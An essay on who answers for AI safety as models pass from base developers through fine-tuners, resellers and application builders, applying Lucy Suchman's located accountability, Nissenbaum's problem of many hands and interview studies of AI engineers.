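# Who answers for safety when an AI model passes through many hands: Suchman's located accountability applied to fine-tuning and API deployment

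## How a model reaches its users, and why responsibility becomes hard to place

Many people who use an AI model get it from a company that did not train it. One organisation trains a large general-purpose model, and others adapt it, host it, sell access to it or build it into a product. The public knows the model by the name of the last organisation to handle it. The release chain is the sequence of parties a model passes through between its first training and its end users. "Upstream" means nearer to the original training, and "downstream" means nearer to the final use. If the product harms someone, or helps someone do harm, it can be hard to say which organisation should have tested for the danger and which should answer for it now, because several had a part in it.

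Nobody has a full map of these links. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, started with 36 large model providers and used a language model to identify business relationships in more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after dropping those that appeared only once or twice. Their map leaves out private deals and is most complete around the big providers. It also includes chip makers, data workers and investors, and it contains loops, since a company can be both supplier and customer to another and user data can flow back into training. "Chain" is therefore a simplification, but it works for following a single model.

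The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued that people who make technology are answerable from the partial position they occupy in its making. Applying her argument to AI models requires knowing what each position lets its holder see and do.

### One model, five parties

In a hypothetical case, one organisation, the base developer, trains a general-purpose model. A second company makes a version of it for questions about medicines. A reseller, which sells access to models it did not train, runs that version on its servers. A pharmacy chain, the application builder, puts the model into its customer app. A customer with a fever asks the app how many painkillers are safe to take, and the app gives a number that is too high.

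The company that made the medicines version fine-tuned an existing model, meaning that it trained the model further on new data. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. The fine-tuner, the party that chooses the data and aims of the further training, collects example questions with the answers it wants. A program compares the model's answers with the desired ones, shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training cost. Because the model uses the same weights for every subject, a change meant for medicines can also alter its answers on other subjects.

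| Party | Can see | Can change | Can test | Can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer | Training data, design, its own test results | Anything in the model before release | The general model, without knowing most later uses | Access through its own servers, but no copy that others hold |
| Fine-tuner | Its own examples and aims | The behaviour of its version | Its version against the original | Its version, if nobody else has a copy |
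| Reseller | Its customers, their traffic, and their requests if it keeps them | Filters and terms of sale | The model, mostly from outside | A customer's access |
| Application builder | The product's purpose and its users | The instructions sent along with each question, the design, the choice of supplier | The finished product | The product |
| End user | The answer and what comes of it | The question | One answer against another source | Their own use |

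The pharmacy chain is best placed to notice a wrong dose, because it alone knows that feverish people are asking. It may be unable to tell whether the error came from the original training, the fine-tuner's examples or its own instructions, and it cannot correct the weights in any case. The base developer could have corrected them before release but had no particular reason to check doses. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, describes a similar split. It says that initial developers have the most insight into a model's design and basic capabilities, but that products inherit risks from the underlying model and downstream decisions alter those risks.

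### Open weights and API access

How much control the base developer keeps after release depends mainly on how it releases the model. Others can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model. A fine-tuner can work on its own machines without telling anyone, and the base developer does not see what people later ask the model. If the developer finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but it cannot recall the old one or make anyone install the new one. The downloaded model keeps the refusals that the developer trained into it, but anyone with a copy can train them out.

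Releasing a model's weights openly has advantages. Outsiders can examine the model closely, and a business that runs its own copy does not depend on a supplier staying in the market. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones in November 2025. But the 2026 edition found misuse of open-weight models harder to prevent and to trace, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*.

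An API is an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on a host's servers. Because every request passes through those servers, the host can record it, filter it, suspend the customer or replace the model overnight. The host can be a reseller that downloads a base developer's open weights and sells API access to them. In that case the reseller can monitor requests and suspend customers, but the base developer cannot.

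A customer can sometimes fine-tune a model without holding its weights. OpenAI's developer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, describes how the customer uploads a file of at least ten example prompts with the desired answers, and OpenAI updates the weights. OpenAI then tests the fine-tuned model in 13 categories of harmful content, including harassment, instructions for self-harm and advice on illicit acts. Each category has a threshold for failed answers, and OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if too many fail. OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits their use. That advice matters for the medicines version because none of the 13 categories covers whether a dose is correct.

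OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027. Finished models will run only until OpenAI retires the base model they were built on. Customers never possess the models they fine-tune through this service, and they cannot keep them after that point. OpenAI will retire GPT-4.1, along with every customer's fine-tuned version of it, on 14 January 2027, three months after the notice.

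### Testing a model and watching over its use

Safety evaluation means testing a model or product for dangerous abilities or harmful behaviour. Evaluators give a particular version questions or tasks and score the results. For the medicines model, they might ask a thousand questions about doses, have pharmacists mark the answers, and then try to get it to give instructions for a poisoning. The score is for that version in that set-up, and may no longer hold after more fine-tuning or with different instructions from the application builder. A good score for the base model is therefore weak evidence that the pharmacy's app is safe.

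Misuse mitigation covers the measures that prevent, detect or stop harmful use, such as filters, checks on customers, monitoring and suspension. Some of this work happens before release, as when a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests. The rest must continue for as long as people use the model, because it depends on what they try. The same pharmacy app could receive questions from a customer with a fever and from someone planning to poison a relative. The U.S. AI Safety Institute lists measuring the risk of misuse, mitigating it before deployment, and monitoring and responding to misuse as separate objectives. It explains that the risk also depends on the motives and resources of malicious people and on society's defences against them, which testing the model cannot determine.

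Tests before release also miss problems. According to the institute's draft, safeguards are often brittle, and a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply once somebody rewords it. The *International AI Safety Report* states that in late 2025, skilled attackers allowed ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Developers respond by adding protections during training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one may catch what another misses. A downloaded model has monitoring only if whoever runs the copy provides it.

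### Causing harm, answering for it and being liable for it

The word "responsible" has several meanings that should be kept separate in these cases. A party is causally responsible if its conduct contributed to the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* treats some influence over an event as a condition of moral responsibility for it, since it makes no sense to blame people for what they could not have avoided. In the case of the wrong dose, the original training data, the fine-tuner's examples and the pharmacy's instructions may all have contributed. A party that contributed is not necessarily at fault, since a fine-tuner who had pharmacists check every example may have helped cause the error without doing anything wrong.

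Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity, but Bovens insists that they be possible, because otherwise the actor is just volunteering information. By this definition, a company that publishes its safety tests is transparent, but it becomes accountable for them only when a particular body can question it about them and act on the answers. Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, where the forums are mostly easy to name, whereas a fine-tuner that puts a model on the internet may have no obvious forum.

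A party is legally liable when a court can order it to pay compensation or impose a penalty on it. Liability is one form of accountability, and Bovens considers it the least ambiguous because courts apply detailed standards. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry objects to the common habit of treating liability as the whole of responsibility, because asking only who must compensate leaves out much of what is useful in the idea, including the duties that come with a role. A party can also be liable for an error it did not cause. The pharmacy chain, for example, may have to compensate its customer for an error that began two companies upstream, while the company where it began never hears about it.

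### Nissenbaum's many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, revisits the argument. She follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in holding that blame requires both causation and fault. When many people work on a system, the most visible causes of a failure often "do not converge with its locus of decision making". For example, an engineer's code may fail because of a decision made by a manager who never saw the code.

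Nissenbaum found the problem of many hands at four levels. Software comes from institutions where no single person is responsible for every decision. Within them, separate groups write different parts of a program and often add parts from outside. The finished program then interacts with other programs that may be unreliable themselves. Finally, the software runs on hardware, and after an accident investigators may be unable to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them was at fault. She named three further barriers to accountability: treating errors as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and the industry's practice of claiming ownership of its software while disclaiming liability for it.

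Bovens identified the same problem in public bodies, where many officials handle a policy before it takes effect, and described four ways a forum can deal with it. It can hold the organisation liable as a single body, make the person at the top answer for everybody, treat every member as answerable for the whole, or judge each individual by their own contribution. The first two are the practical ones, because the forum does not have to find out who did what. But they require an organisation with a legal identity and a head, and the five parties behind the pharmacy app share neither. Contracts connect some of them, but others may be connected only because one downloaded the other's file. That leaves judging each party by its contribution, which requires the most detailed knowledge of what happened inside each firm.

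Reused models make that knowledge harder to get. Cooper and colleagues point out that a company building on a pre-trained model takes in a component that many people have already worked on. The company's particular use of the model also differs from the general purposes the first company designed it for. If the first company never specified what its model was suitable for, it may be partly to blame. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge. That is plausible when one firm holds all the records, but less so when they are spread across several firms, some of which do not know that the others exist.

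### What Cobbe, Veale and Singh add

In Nissenbaum's description, a vendor might use parts made by others, but it delivered a finished product. This relies on modularity, which means building software from parts that can be used without knowing how they work inside. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the parts now often stay with their makers and run as services over the internet. The pharmacy's app calls the model each time a customer types a question, and it might also call a translation service, but only if the question is in Polish. Each supplier controls its own part, and they depend on one another to produce the outcome without any joint agreement. The companies involved can also differ from one question to the next.

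A large provider loses little if one customer leaves, but the customer's product may stop working without the provider. Cobbe and colleagues trace the provider's power to this imbalance, which lets providers offer standard contracts on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, reserve the right to change or withdraw a service, and disclaim liability for what happens through the service. They give an example from European data protection law, under which the customer of an AI service will probably count as the "controller", with the main legal duties. The provider may count as a mere "processor" acting on instructions, even though it largely determined how the service behaves.

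Problems also spread downstream, so if a facial recognition service performs poorly on some groups of people, every application that relies on it inherits the fault. Testing the parts separately is not enough to test the whole system, because each tester may have had different threats in mind. An application's builder may discover a problem only when the product does something unexpected, and may then struggle to find its source or know what to do about it.

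The paper's most useful idea for the cases that follow is the accountability horizon, the point in a supply chain beyond which a party cannot see who else is involved or what they do. It is usually one or two steps away. The pharmacy chain knows the reseller and perhaps the fine-tuner, but the base developer may never have heard of the pharmacy, even if it knows the fine-tuner. To assess risk properly, a party must know both how the model was made and where people use it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no party has enough knowledge of both, or enough control over both, to do this reliably. They therefore doubt that laws centred on risk management suit such chains. They think customer checks and monitoring by the provider would help, but would also reach only a step or two.

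They base their claim about "many cases" on legal analysis and examples, not a count. The horizon also matters less where one company fills several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains models and runs its own chatbot on them, so it can examine both how that chatbot's models were trained and how the chatbot is used.

Cobbe and colleagues still want the parties in the chain held accountable, each according to what it actually does for the others. Some parties affect the outcome a great deal, while others supply only supporting services that hardly affect it, and no party is responsible for the entire chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) proposes allocating accountability by contribution to the risk, knowledge of it, control, and capacity to prevent it. These criteria can point to different companies. If the fine-tuner's examples caused the wrong dose, the fine-tuner contributed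 most to the harm, but the pharmacy chain knew most about the people asking, and the reseller could have cut off the model within minutes if anyone had told it about the problem.

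## Suchman's argument and the law firm project behind it

Lucy Suchman developed her account of responsibility while working for Xerox, a company that made office machines. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she joined its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) as a research intern in 1979, finished a doctorate in anthropology in 1984, and headed a research group on work practice and technology from 1989. She and her colleagues studied people at work in an airport, a state transport department and, according to her university profile, *Professor Lucy Suchman*, "a large Silicon Valley law firm", and built prototype systems for the work they observed. The group disbanded in 2000, as Suchman (2011) recalls in *Work practice and technology*, and she moved to Lancaster University.

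Suchman published several versions of the argument. The first, *Working relations of technology production and use* (Suchman, 1993), appeared in a journal on computer-supported cooperative work, and a shorter one appeared in an edited book in 1999. She revised it for a seminar in October 2000, and Lancaster put that draft online as *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (Suchman, 2000). She described the draft as a work in progress, though it is nearly identical to the final journal article, *Located accountabilities in technology production* (Suchman, 2002). Each version compares three positions that a designer can take. In 1993 she called them "incommensurate alternatives", meaning that they share no common measure. By 2002 she called them simply alternatives, and said that her own work only partly lived up to the one she favoured.

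### Haraway's situated knowledges

Suchman took her main idea from Donna Haraway, a feminist historian of science. Haraway's *Situated Knowledges* (1988) attacked the belief that a scientist can describe the world from no particular position, which she called the "god trick". One of her examples is the colour photograph of Jupiter in a coffee-table book. People made the picture from digital signals sent back by a space probe, but it looks like a plain record of what is there, and a reader who takes it for one will not think to ask how they made it.

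Haraway was just as critical of relativism, the view that every standpoint is as good as every other, because it also excuses people from saying where they stand. She wanted people to state the position they look from and the instruments they use, so that people who stand elsewhere can challenge them. She considered this the only kind of objectivity available. It also makes people answerable. Haraway defined "irresponsible" as "unable to be called into account", and nobody can call speakers to account without knowing where they stand.

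Haraway wrote about people being answerable for what they learn to see. Suchman extended this to what they learn to build, because a design puts somebody's knowledge into material form. For example, someone who designs a database with a single field for a document's date assumes that a document has one date, perhaps because of the documents they know.

### Three positions for a designer

Suchman uses the term "design from nowhere" for work in which anonymous professionals define a problem, make themselves indispensable to solving it, and deliver the solution to users they imagine in no particular place. This suits a company that wants to sell the same product everywhere, because the product has to work once it leaves the people who made it. It also hides responsibility, because designers who see themselves as creating a free-standing object have little reason to study the other people involved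 in making and using it. If the object fails, nobody has a record of the decisions and adjustments made along the way.

Detached intimacy describes people absorbed in their own laboratory or firm and remote from everyone else. Suchman draws on Ina Wagner, who described how technical communities pick out the parts of reality that their existing ways of thinking can handle. Their members assume they all share one view of the world, so the point of anyone's work seems self-evident. A lab or a computer screen keeps practical difficulties at a distance until the product leaves the building. Suchman also cites Gideon Kunda's study of a high-technology company whose management used "corporate culture" to get engineers to adopt the company's goals as their own.

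Designers in this position may feel strongly responsible, but to their employer. In Suchman's words, detached intimacy "yields up responsibility to the relations of employment". An engineer who meets every internal target can honestly believe she has done her duty while knowing almost nothing about the people who use the product.

Suchman recommends located accountability, in which designers give up the idea that they control a technology, which she considers an illusion, and find out where they stand among the people who make, sell, adapt and use it. They will never see the whole network. She describes her own company as a huge network of people and things, most of which she had never met and was only dimly aware of. Designers therefore have to learn from people in other positions and keep asking how to proceed responsibly as the situation changes. This recommendation is much vaguer than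 her criticism of the other two positions, and she relies on her own projects to supply the detail.

### From a partial view to being answerable

Suchman holds that limited knowledge does not excuse the people who make technology. She goes further and says that having a partial view is precisely what makes them responsible. She does not set this out as a formal argument, but with some premises from Haraway it runs roughly as follows:

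1. Everyone who makes a technology knows and acts from a particular position, and sees only part of how people make and use it.
2. Nobody has a complete view, so there is no all-seeing party to whom the others could leave the responsibility.
3. Others can call a person to account for a decision only if they can find out who made it and from what position.
4. Makers take part in the practices that shape what they see and build, and can do something to change those practices.
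5. Therefore makers are answerable for what they see and build from their own positions, and the limits of their view do not excuse them.

The step from a partial view to responsibility fails without the premise about taking part. A bus passenger has a partial view of the road but is not answerable for the driving, having no part in it. Suchman accepts the premise, since she asks designers to take responsibility for "our participation". In a later chapter, *Agencies in Technology Design*, she quotes the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad to similar effect, that people are responsible for the world they live in because it comes out of practices "that we have a role in shaping". A more careful version of Suchman's claim would be that taking part makes people answerable, and that a partial view does not excuse them.

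The partial view matters to the argument because a designer always sees from some position, so others can ask what she could see from it, what she chose not to look at, and whom she might have consulted. Someone who could see everything, from no particular position, would make no choices about where to look, and others would have no such choices to ask about.

A harder problem is that people ordinarily accept ignorance as an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a man who presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill that a woman is standing on. She falls and breaks her arm. Whether he is to blame seems to depend on what he knew. Philosophers disagree about whether he is to blame if he did not know because he had never tried to find out. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes one view on which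 people are culpable for their ignorance only if they knew they should have informed themselves better. On a rival view, they are culpable whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern.

The company that fine-tuned the medicines model in the pharmacy example might never have asked who would use it. If blame depends on awareness, the company would be to blame only if it realised that it ought to ask, whereas if blame depends on concern, it would be to blame if it did not ask because it did not care. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes a further debate over whether people must foresee the consequences of their behaviour to be responsible for them. This matters for base developers, who cannot foresee most uses of a general-purpose model.

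Suchman takes no side in these debates. She does not need to if "answerable" means roughly what Bovens means by accountable, which is having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it. Whichever theory of blame is right, the fine-tuner can owe an explanation for not asking, and "we had no way of knowing" may be a good one. On this reading the argument holds, but it establishes only a duty to explain, which is less than Suchman's wording suggests. It leaves open who is to blame and who should pay.

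Suchman admits that so many layers separated each person at Xerox from the results of their work that no individual was really responsible for what they all produced together. This is close to Nissenbaum's problem of many hands. But she argues that people also have responsibilities towards the process of production, and that they keep these even when no individual controls the result. In the later chapter she writes that people meet their responsibility "neither through control nor abdication", but by staying critically and practically involved.

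### The document coders

The law firm project put these ideas into practice with mixed results. Written as the project was ending, *Reflections on a Work-Oriented Design Project* (Blomberg, Suchman and Trigg, 1994) describes the work. Xerox was developing technologies to connect paper and electronic documents, including software that could interpret marks on a scanned page. The researchers chose a law firm because its work depended heavily on documents and was partway through the move from paper to computers. They gained access through the firm's Director of Technology, who introduced them to the attorneys on its technology committee.

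Part of the firm's business was defending companies in lawsuits. A case could involve hundreds of thousands of paper documents from the client's files, and the firm had a legal duty to turn over the relevant ones to the other side. Ideally, every page was numbered first, and junior attorneys then picked out the documents the other side was entitled to see. The litigation support department recorded each one's type and some of its contents in a database, which paralegals later searched to find the paper originals.

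A senior attorney described this process to the researchers several times. Attorneys did the "subjective" coding, deciding which issues in the case a document bore on. For the "objective" coding, typing in the sender, recipient and date, the senior attorney said that "ideally, you hire chimpanzees". Attorneys told the researchers that the litigation support department's work was mindless and a prime target for automation or outsourcing. The attorneys had seen little of that work because the department was on a lower floor where they seldom went.

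When the researchers went there, they found a lively group of temporary workers, many with bachelor's degrees. Their supervisor was a former paralegal who knew databases well and insisted that this one be accurate. The coders received boxes of hundreds of sheets of paper and had to decide where one document ended and the next began. They could not rely on paper clips, so they had to read enough of each page to tell whether it belonged with its neighbours. If somebody had written, signed and faxed an agreement on three different days, the coder also had to choose the date most useful to an attorney searching for it.

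The supervisor thought her staff knew the documents well enough to take over some of the junior attorneys' coding. She also thought the attorneys underused the database because they did not know what it could do. The researchers now had two conflicting descriptions of the same work. Haraway says there is good reason to think people in subordinate positions see better, but warns against romanticising their view or treating it as innocent. The researchers watched both groups rather than simply take the supervisor's word. They found that the attorneys' work included plenty of tedious routine, as the attorneys ruefully agreed when the researchers pointed it out, and that the coders had to exercise judgement all the time.

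The prototype they designed with the coders was meant to remove the tedium from the work and leave the judgement to the coders. A coder could circle and label names on a paper document. After the page was scanned, the software read the circled text and filled in part of the database entry, which the coder checked and corrected beside an image of the page. Suchman remarks in a note that companies usually think about such work differently, asking designers to get more out of expensive workers and to automate cheap ones away.

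### The plan to send the work abroad

The researchers had been working on this design for some time when the Director of Technology telephoned to ask about their progress. When he heard that the design concerned document coding, he told them that senior management was seriously considering closing the department and shipping the documents to the Philippines to cut costs. He said the quality of the data would be "guaranteed" but did not explain how. The supervisor did not yet know the extent of the plan, and he asked the researchers not to tell her.

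They kept the secret and offered the Director a progress report on the coding work. They then called the supervisor to go through what they planned to say. They told her they wanted to be sure they were not misrepresenting her department, and asked whether she had anything to add. They gave the presentation to the Director and one litigation attorney, stressing how much interpretation the coding required and arguing that the firm would lose the value of that interpretation if it automated the work or sent it elsewhere.

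By Suchman's standard this was an awkward compromise. The researchers wanted to speak partly on the supervisor's behalf, but she reviewed their report without knowing how much might depend on it. If she had known about the plan, she might have told them to say something quite different. They also had their own access to protect, since they had come into the firm through the Director and probably could not have stayed if they had broken his confidence. In 1994 they wrote that they had tried to resolve the dilemma, and in 2002 Suchman added the qualifier "at least partially".

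The decision belonged to senior management, and Suchman says the researchers did not expect one presentation to change it. Their design never went beyond a research prototype. The coders' own effort seems to have helped most. When the researchers arrived, coders filled in paper forms and colleagues typed the contents into the database. The department began entering the information directly, which cut its costs, and it successfully rebutted outside firms' claims that they could do accurate work for much less. Its place in the firm then seemed secure "for the moment", and neither account covers what happened later.

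All of this comes from the researchers, who were not neutral about their own project. There is no statement from the supervisor, the coders or the managers, and the researchers say only that they hope the presentation had some influence. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that people with authority over the work were badly mistaken about what it involved, which the researchers found out by going to the floor where the coders worked.

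### Hand-offs and the work they hide

Suchman traces such mistakes to the way companies divide the making of technology into hand-offs, in which one group passes a technology to the next as a finished thing whose inner workings the next group need not know. She encountered this idea in the early 1980s, when designers at Xerox expected the company's anthropologists to study people at work and deliver "design implications". She could not do it, and for several years she took this as a personal failing before deciding that the fault lay in the division of labour. Much of what the anthropologists had learned was tied to how they had learned it, and they could not package it for someone who had not been there.

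Suchman describes how a technology keeps changing hands after it leaves its designers. Product developers pass it to sales and marketing, who pass it to third-party developers and system integrators (firms that combine products from different makers into a working whole). It then goes to purchasers, to the local staff who put it into service, and finally to end users. She also notes that computer systems are rarely finished products, because they need continuing support and redesign. She thinks this helps explain the growth of "value-added resellers, systems integrators and the like" between maker and user.

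Suchman already mentions the companies in the middle of the chain, so applying her account to fine-tuners and resellers of AI models does not stretch it very far. But she only mentions those intermediary companies, and she did her fieldwork in a research laboratory and in the workplaces of potential users. She reports nothing about what a reseller could see or what it owed to anyone.

Whenever a technology changes hands, somebody has to install, adjust, explain and repair it until it fits its new surroundings. This is called articulation work, and Suchman (1994) argues in *Supporting articulation work* that technologies cannot succeed without it.

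Few people notice this work, because the maker sees a completed sale and the buyer expects a finished product. The pharmacy chain's staff do articulation work when they write the instructions that accompany each customer's question, and the fine-tuner may never learn what they wrote. Cen and colleagues, summarising an interview study of AI engineers, similarly note that people may take responsibility only for the components they directly control.

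### Partial translation

Suchman proposes replacing hand-offs with mutual learning and "partial translations". A partial translation gives one group enough of another group's knowledge to act on, though the two groups still know different things. The other half of the law firm project is a good example. An attorney whom the researchers call M kept a cabinet of model documents, which he and his colleagues reused when drafting new ones. The researchers scanned 862 of the documents, about a quarter of the total, and built a system for searching them.

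Search software usually ignores very common words such as "and" and "the". At the law firm, "corporation" and "agreement" were just as useless for telling documents apart. The researchers showed Xerox's product developers a video of another attorney criticising the words the system used to group its results. The developers saw the problem at once, and one of them proposed giving each collection of documents its own list of words to ignore. This improvement did not require the developers to learn law or the attorneys to learn how a search index works.

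Other knowledge never reached the developers. The prototype ran on a workstation that was incompatible with the firm's computers, so the researchers could not properly investigate what would happen if M's colleagues shared the files over a network, including who should be able to read or change them. M and a product team at Xerox both liked the idea of trying his documents in an early version of a compatible product, but the team had deadlines and no spare resources, and the trial did not happen. These problems arose even though Blomberg and her colleagues had willing partners on both sides and worked for the same company as the developers. Firms connected only by a contract or a download would presumably find it harder to pass on such knowledge.

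Suchman doubts that common standards can replace this kind of exchange. She cites a PARC report on document exchange formats, which were supposed to work everywhere but had instead produced "islands of customization". She also points out that a company can use standardisation to gain control of something others cannot do without. An API can put its provider in that position, for the reasons Cobbe and colleagues give.

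Suchman closes the paper with five recommendations for people who design technology:

1. Recognise the visible and invisible work behind a technical system, find your own place in it, and take responsibility for your part.
2. Understand that using a technology means fitting it into a local setting, often far from where its designers worked.
3. Accept that no person or device has more than limited power over how a technology is made and used.
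4. Connect technologies through partial translations, and do not rely on a universal language.
5. Value mixed systems that people have skilfully fitted together over uniform ones that dominate everything else.

Taking responsibility is compatible with accepting limited power if responsibility follows from taking part, as it does in the more careful version of Suchman's argument. A base developer cannot control everything people do with a model, but it can still find out who adapts it, tell them what it knows about the model's faults, and listen when they report new ones.

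### What the account leaves open

If the pharmacy's customer sues over the wrong dose, Suchman's argument gives the court a reason to question all the companies involved, but no rule for deciding how much each should pay. She was probably not looking for such a rule, since she says in *Agencies in Technology Design* that accountability is not a matter of identifying authorship "in any simple sense". She also does not name a forum of the kind Bovens requires. She hopes for "collective knowledge" of the positions from which people make and use technology, but does not say who should gather it or who could compel a reluctant company to contribute.

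She also does not discuss malicious users. The people in the law firm disagreed about status, costs and jobs, but all of them wanted the database for its intended purpose. Her main practical proposal is to take unfinished technology to the places where people will use it and work on it with them. That could have helped the pharmacy chain discover that customers ask about doses when they are feverish, but it would not have identified the customer planning to poison a relative, who has every reason to hide why they are asking. Reducing misuse takes measures that work without the user's cooperation, such as monitoring and suspension. The cases are better evidence than the law firm on the separate question of whether her account works for a whole industry.

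Four questions drawn from her account apply to each of those cases. The first is who could see the danger. At the law firm, the coders could see how easily a careless choice of date might hide a document from a search, but the attorneys who thought the work mindless could not. The second is who could change what caused the danger. The coders could and did improve their own methods, but only senior management could decide whether to keep the department.

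Suchman distrusts usability tests in closed laboratories because a technology can pass them and still be wrong for the place where people use it. An answer to the question of who tested a technology therefore has to say what the testers examined and under what conditions. The Director of Technology reported a guarantee of quality from abroad but mentioned no test.

Identifying who was accountable means finding out who had to explain their conduct, to whom, and what could happen to them if the explanation was poor. The supervisor had to justify her department's costs against those of outside competitors. As long as the plan stayed secret, management did not have to explain to her why it was considering closing the department.

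## Twenty-seven AI engineers on whose job it is to prevent harm

Engineers who build AI out of other people's components often accept that it could do harm, but think preventing that harm is somebody else's job. *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) reports this from interviews with 27 of them and interprets it using Suchman's idea of located accountability. David Gray Widder was then a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Dawn Nafus worked at Intel Labs. They posted the paper in September 2022, and a journal published it the following year.

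The participants came from North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. They included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers, as well as four researchers at three universities and seven contributors to six open-source projects. Widder and Nafus found them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and introductions from other participants. The interviews were semi-structured, with prepared questions and room to pursue whatever came up, and most lasted about an hour. The researchers wrote descriptive memos after interviews, kept a running memo on themes, and discussed the themes every week. This is a good way to learn how people reason about their work, but it cannot show how common each view is, and the paper gives hardly any counts.

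### Passing responsibility along the chain

Widder and Nafus describe how a camera system that detects people at the edge of a power plant might come about. It could begin as academic research, become a ready-trained model in a free software library, and need more training when a systems integrator fits it to the plant's equipment. Each step narrows what the software is for. The participants believed that engineers have more control over the software's effects when it has fewer possible uses, so those who worked far from any particular use felt they had little to answer for.

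Near the top of the chain, an academic researcher had developed a general procedure for improving machine-learning models and liked that its uses were potentially endless. When the interviewer asked whether any of those uses would concern him, he could think only of general ways people can abuse machine learning. Widder and Nafus object that a procedure for making models work better will also make harmful ones work better. One participant at this end of the chain compared his work to making equipment for producing pipes. If a buyer used the equipment to make gun barrels, he did not know how he could stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun".

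In the middle of the supply chain, an engineer assembled open-source components into demonstrations of machine translation, which he released for others to build on. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework, because other people had written it. He also did not think it was his job to check the translations for bias. The demonstrations were meant to show speed and accuracy, and he assumed that any engineer who used them would already know about bias. He thought "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". But he had chosen the components and could have examined them first, and he could have tested for bias as well as speed. He began the interview by apologising that his project was too simple to be much use to ethics research, and Widder and Nafus did not think he was making excuses.

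Responsibility shifted again at the bottom of the chain. A technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality products for the defence industry knew what the products were for and worried that a fault would make the company look bad. His company vetted its customers, which engineers higher up the chain felt unable to do. But programme managers dealt with those customers, and he was glad, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He sometimes had to join their conversations with customers and thought he shouldn't have to. He also distrusted his supplier, Facebook, whose headsets the products ran on.

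The participants were partly right about control. A company near the end of the chain can choose its customers but, like the pharmacy chain with its wrong dose, may be unable to change the model. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 312,868 security discussions from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub, and analysed 753 of them closely. They found that developers often had no concrete solution for problems in the models and data themselves. So an upstream engineer who leaves a danger for the client to handle may be leaving it to someone who cannot remove its cause.

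Experts on AI risk place responsibility much further up the supply chain than the translation engineer did. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who typically rated developers of general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible for nearly all of 24 risks. However, the experts were judging who ought to act, while the engineers were describing what they thought their jobs included.

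### Modularity, scale and paperwork

Programmers have relied on modularity since the 1970s and are used to not knowing how other people's code works. Widder and Nafus argue that engineers extend this habit from code to people. They come to see not knowing their customers or suppliers as good practice, and dealing with the effects on other people becomes another task a manager can assign to someone else.

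One participant did no work on ethics because nobody had given him time for it. At another company, software engineers often filled in the ethics assessments, while a user-experience researcher, who talked to customers, understood that filling them in was not his role. A student building software to detect cancer did not know what the X-ray machine looked like, so he could not judge how the amount of light had affected his images. Better documentation of the data would have helped him only partly, because he lacked the knowledge to interpret it.

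Modularity is probably only part of the explanation. An engineer may have no time for ethics because a manager wants the product finished, and Widder and Nafus also mention the profit motive. Their interviews cannot separate these causes. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) found a similar narrowing among people with less commercial reason to ignore ethical problems. They interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems for combating human trafficking, from police and researchers to organisations that support survivors. Many had genuine ethical commitments, but their professions and institutions shaped which problems they recognised as ethical, and they acted on some concerns while narrowing or postponing others. Dividing work between professions may be enough to limit what people feel answerable for, whether or not the software is modular.

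Growth also separates engineers from their customers. A participant who did user research for a machine-learning framework knew its current clients and believed none of them did harm. After the public release, he expected perhaps 10,000 clients and no practical way to keep track of them. Staff at the virtual-reality company had met most of their customers in person, but the technical lead said this would not scale either. Others treated growth as a reason not to address ethics. One feared that raising it with every customer would delay sales at a company that was already losing customers.

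Companies asked their engineers for safety documents, chiefly ethics assessments and model cards. A model card describes what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Many engineers preferred to work on features that customers would notice. One team had a contractor write its first model card, and one woman felt stuck with the "release steps" that nobody else wanted. People filling in the forms often lacked the knowledge or authority to answer. For example, a participant who worked on body scanning felt that questions about the wider product and business were not his to answer. When a team writes a model card mainly to get a release approved, it accounts for its work to the approver rather than to the people who will use the model next.

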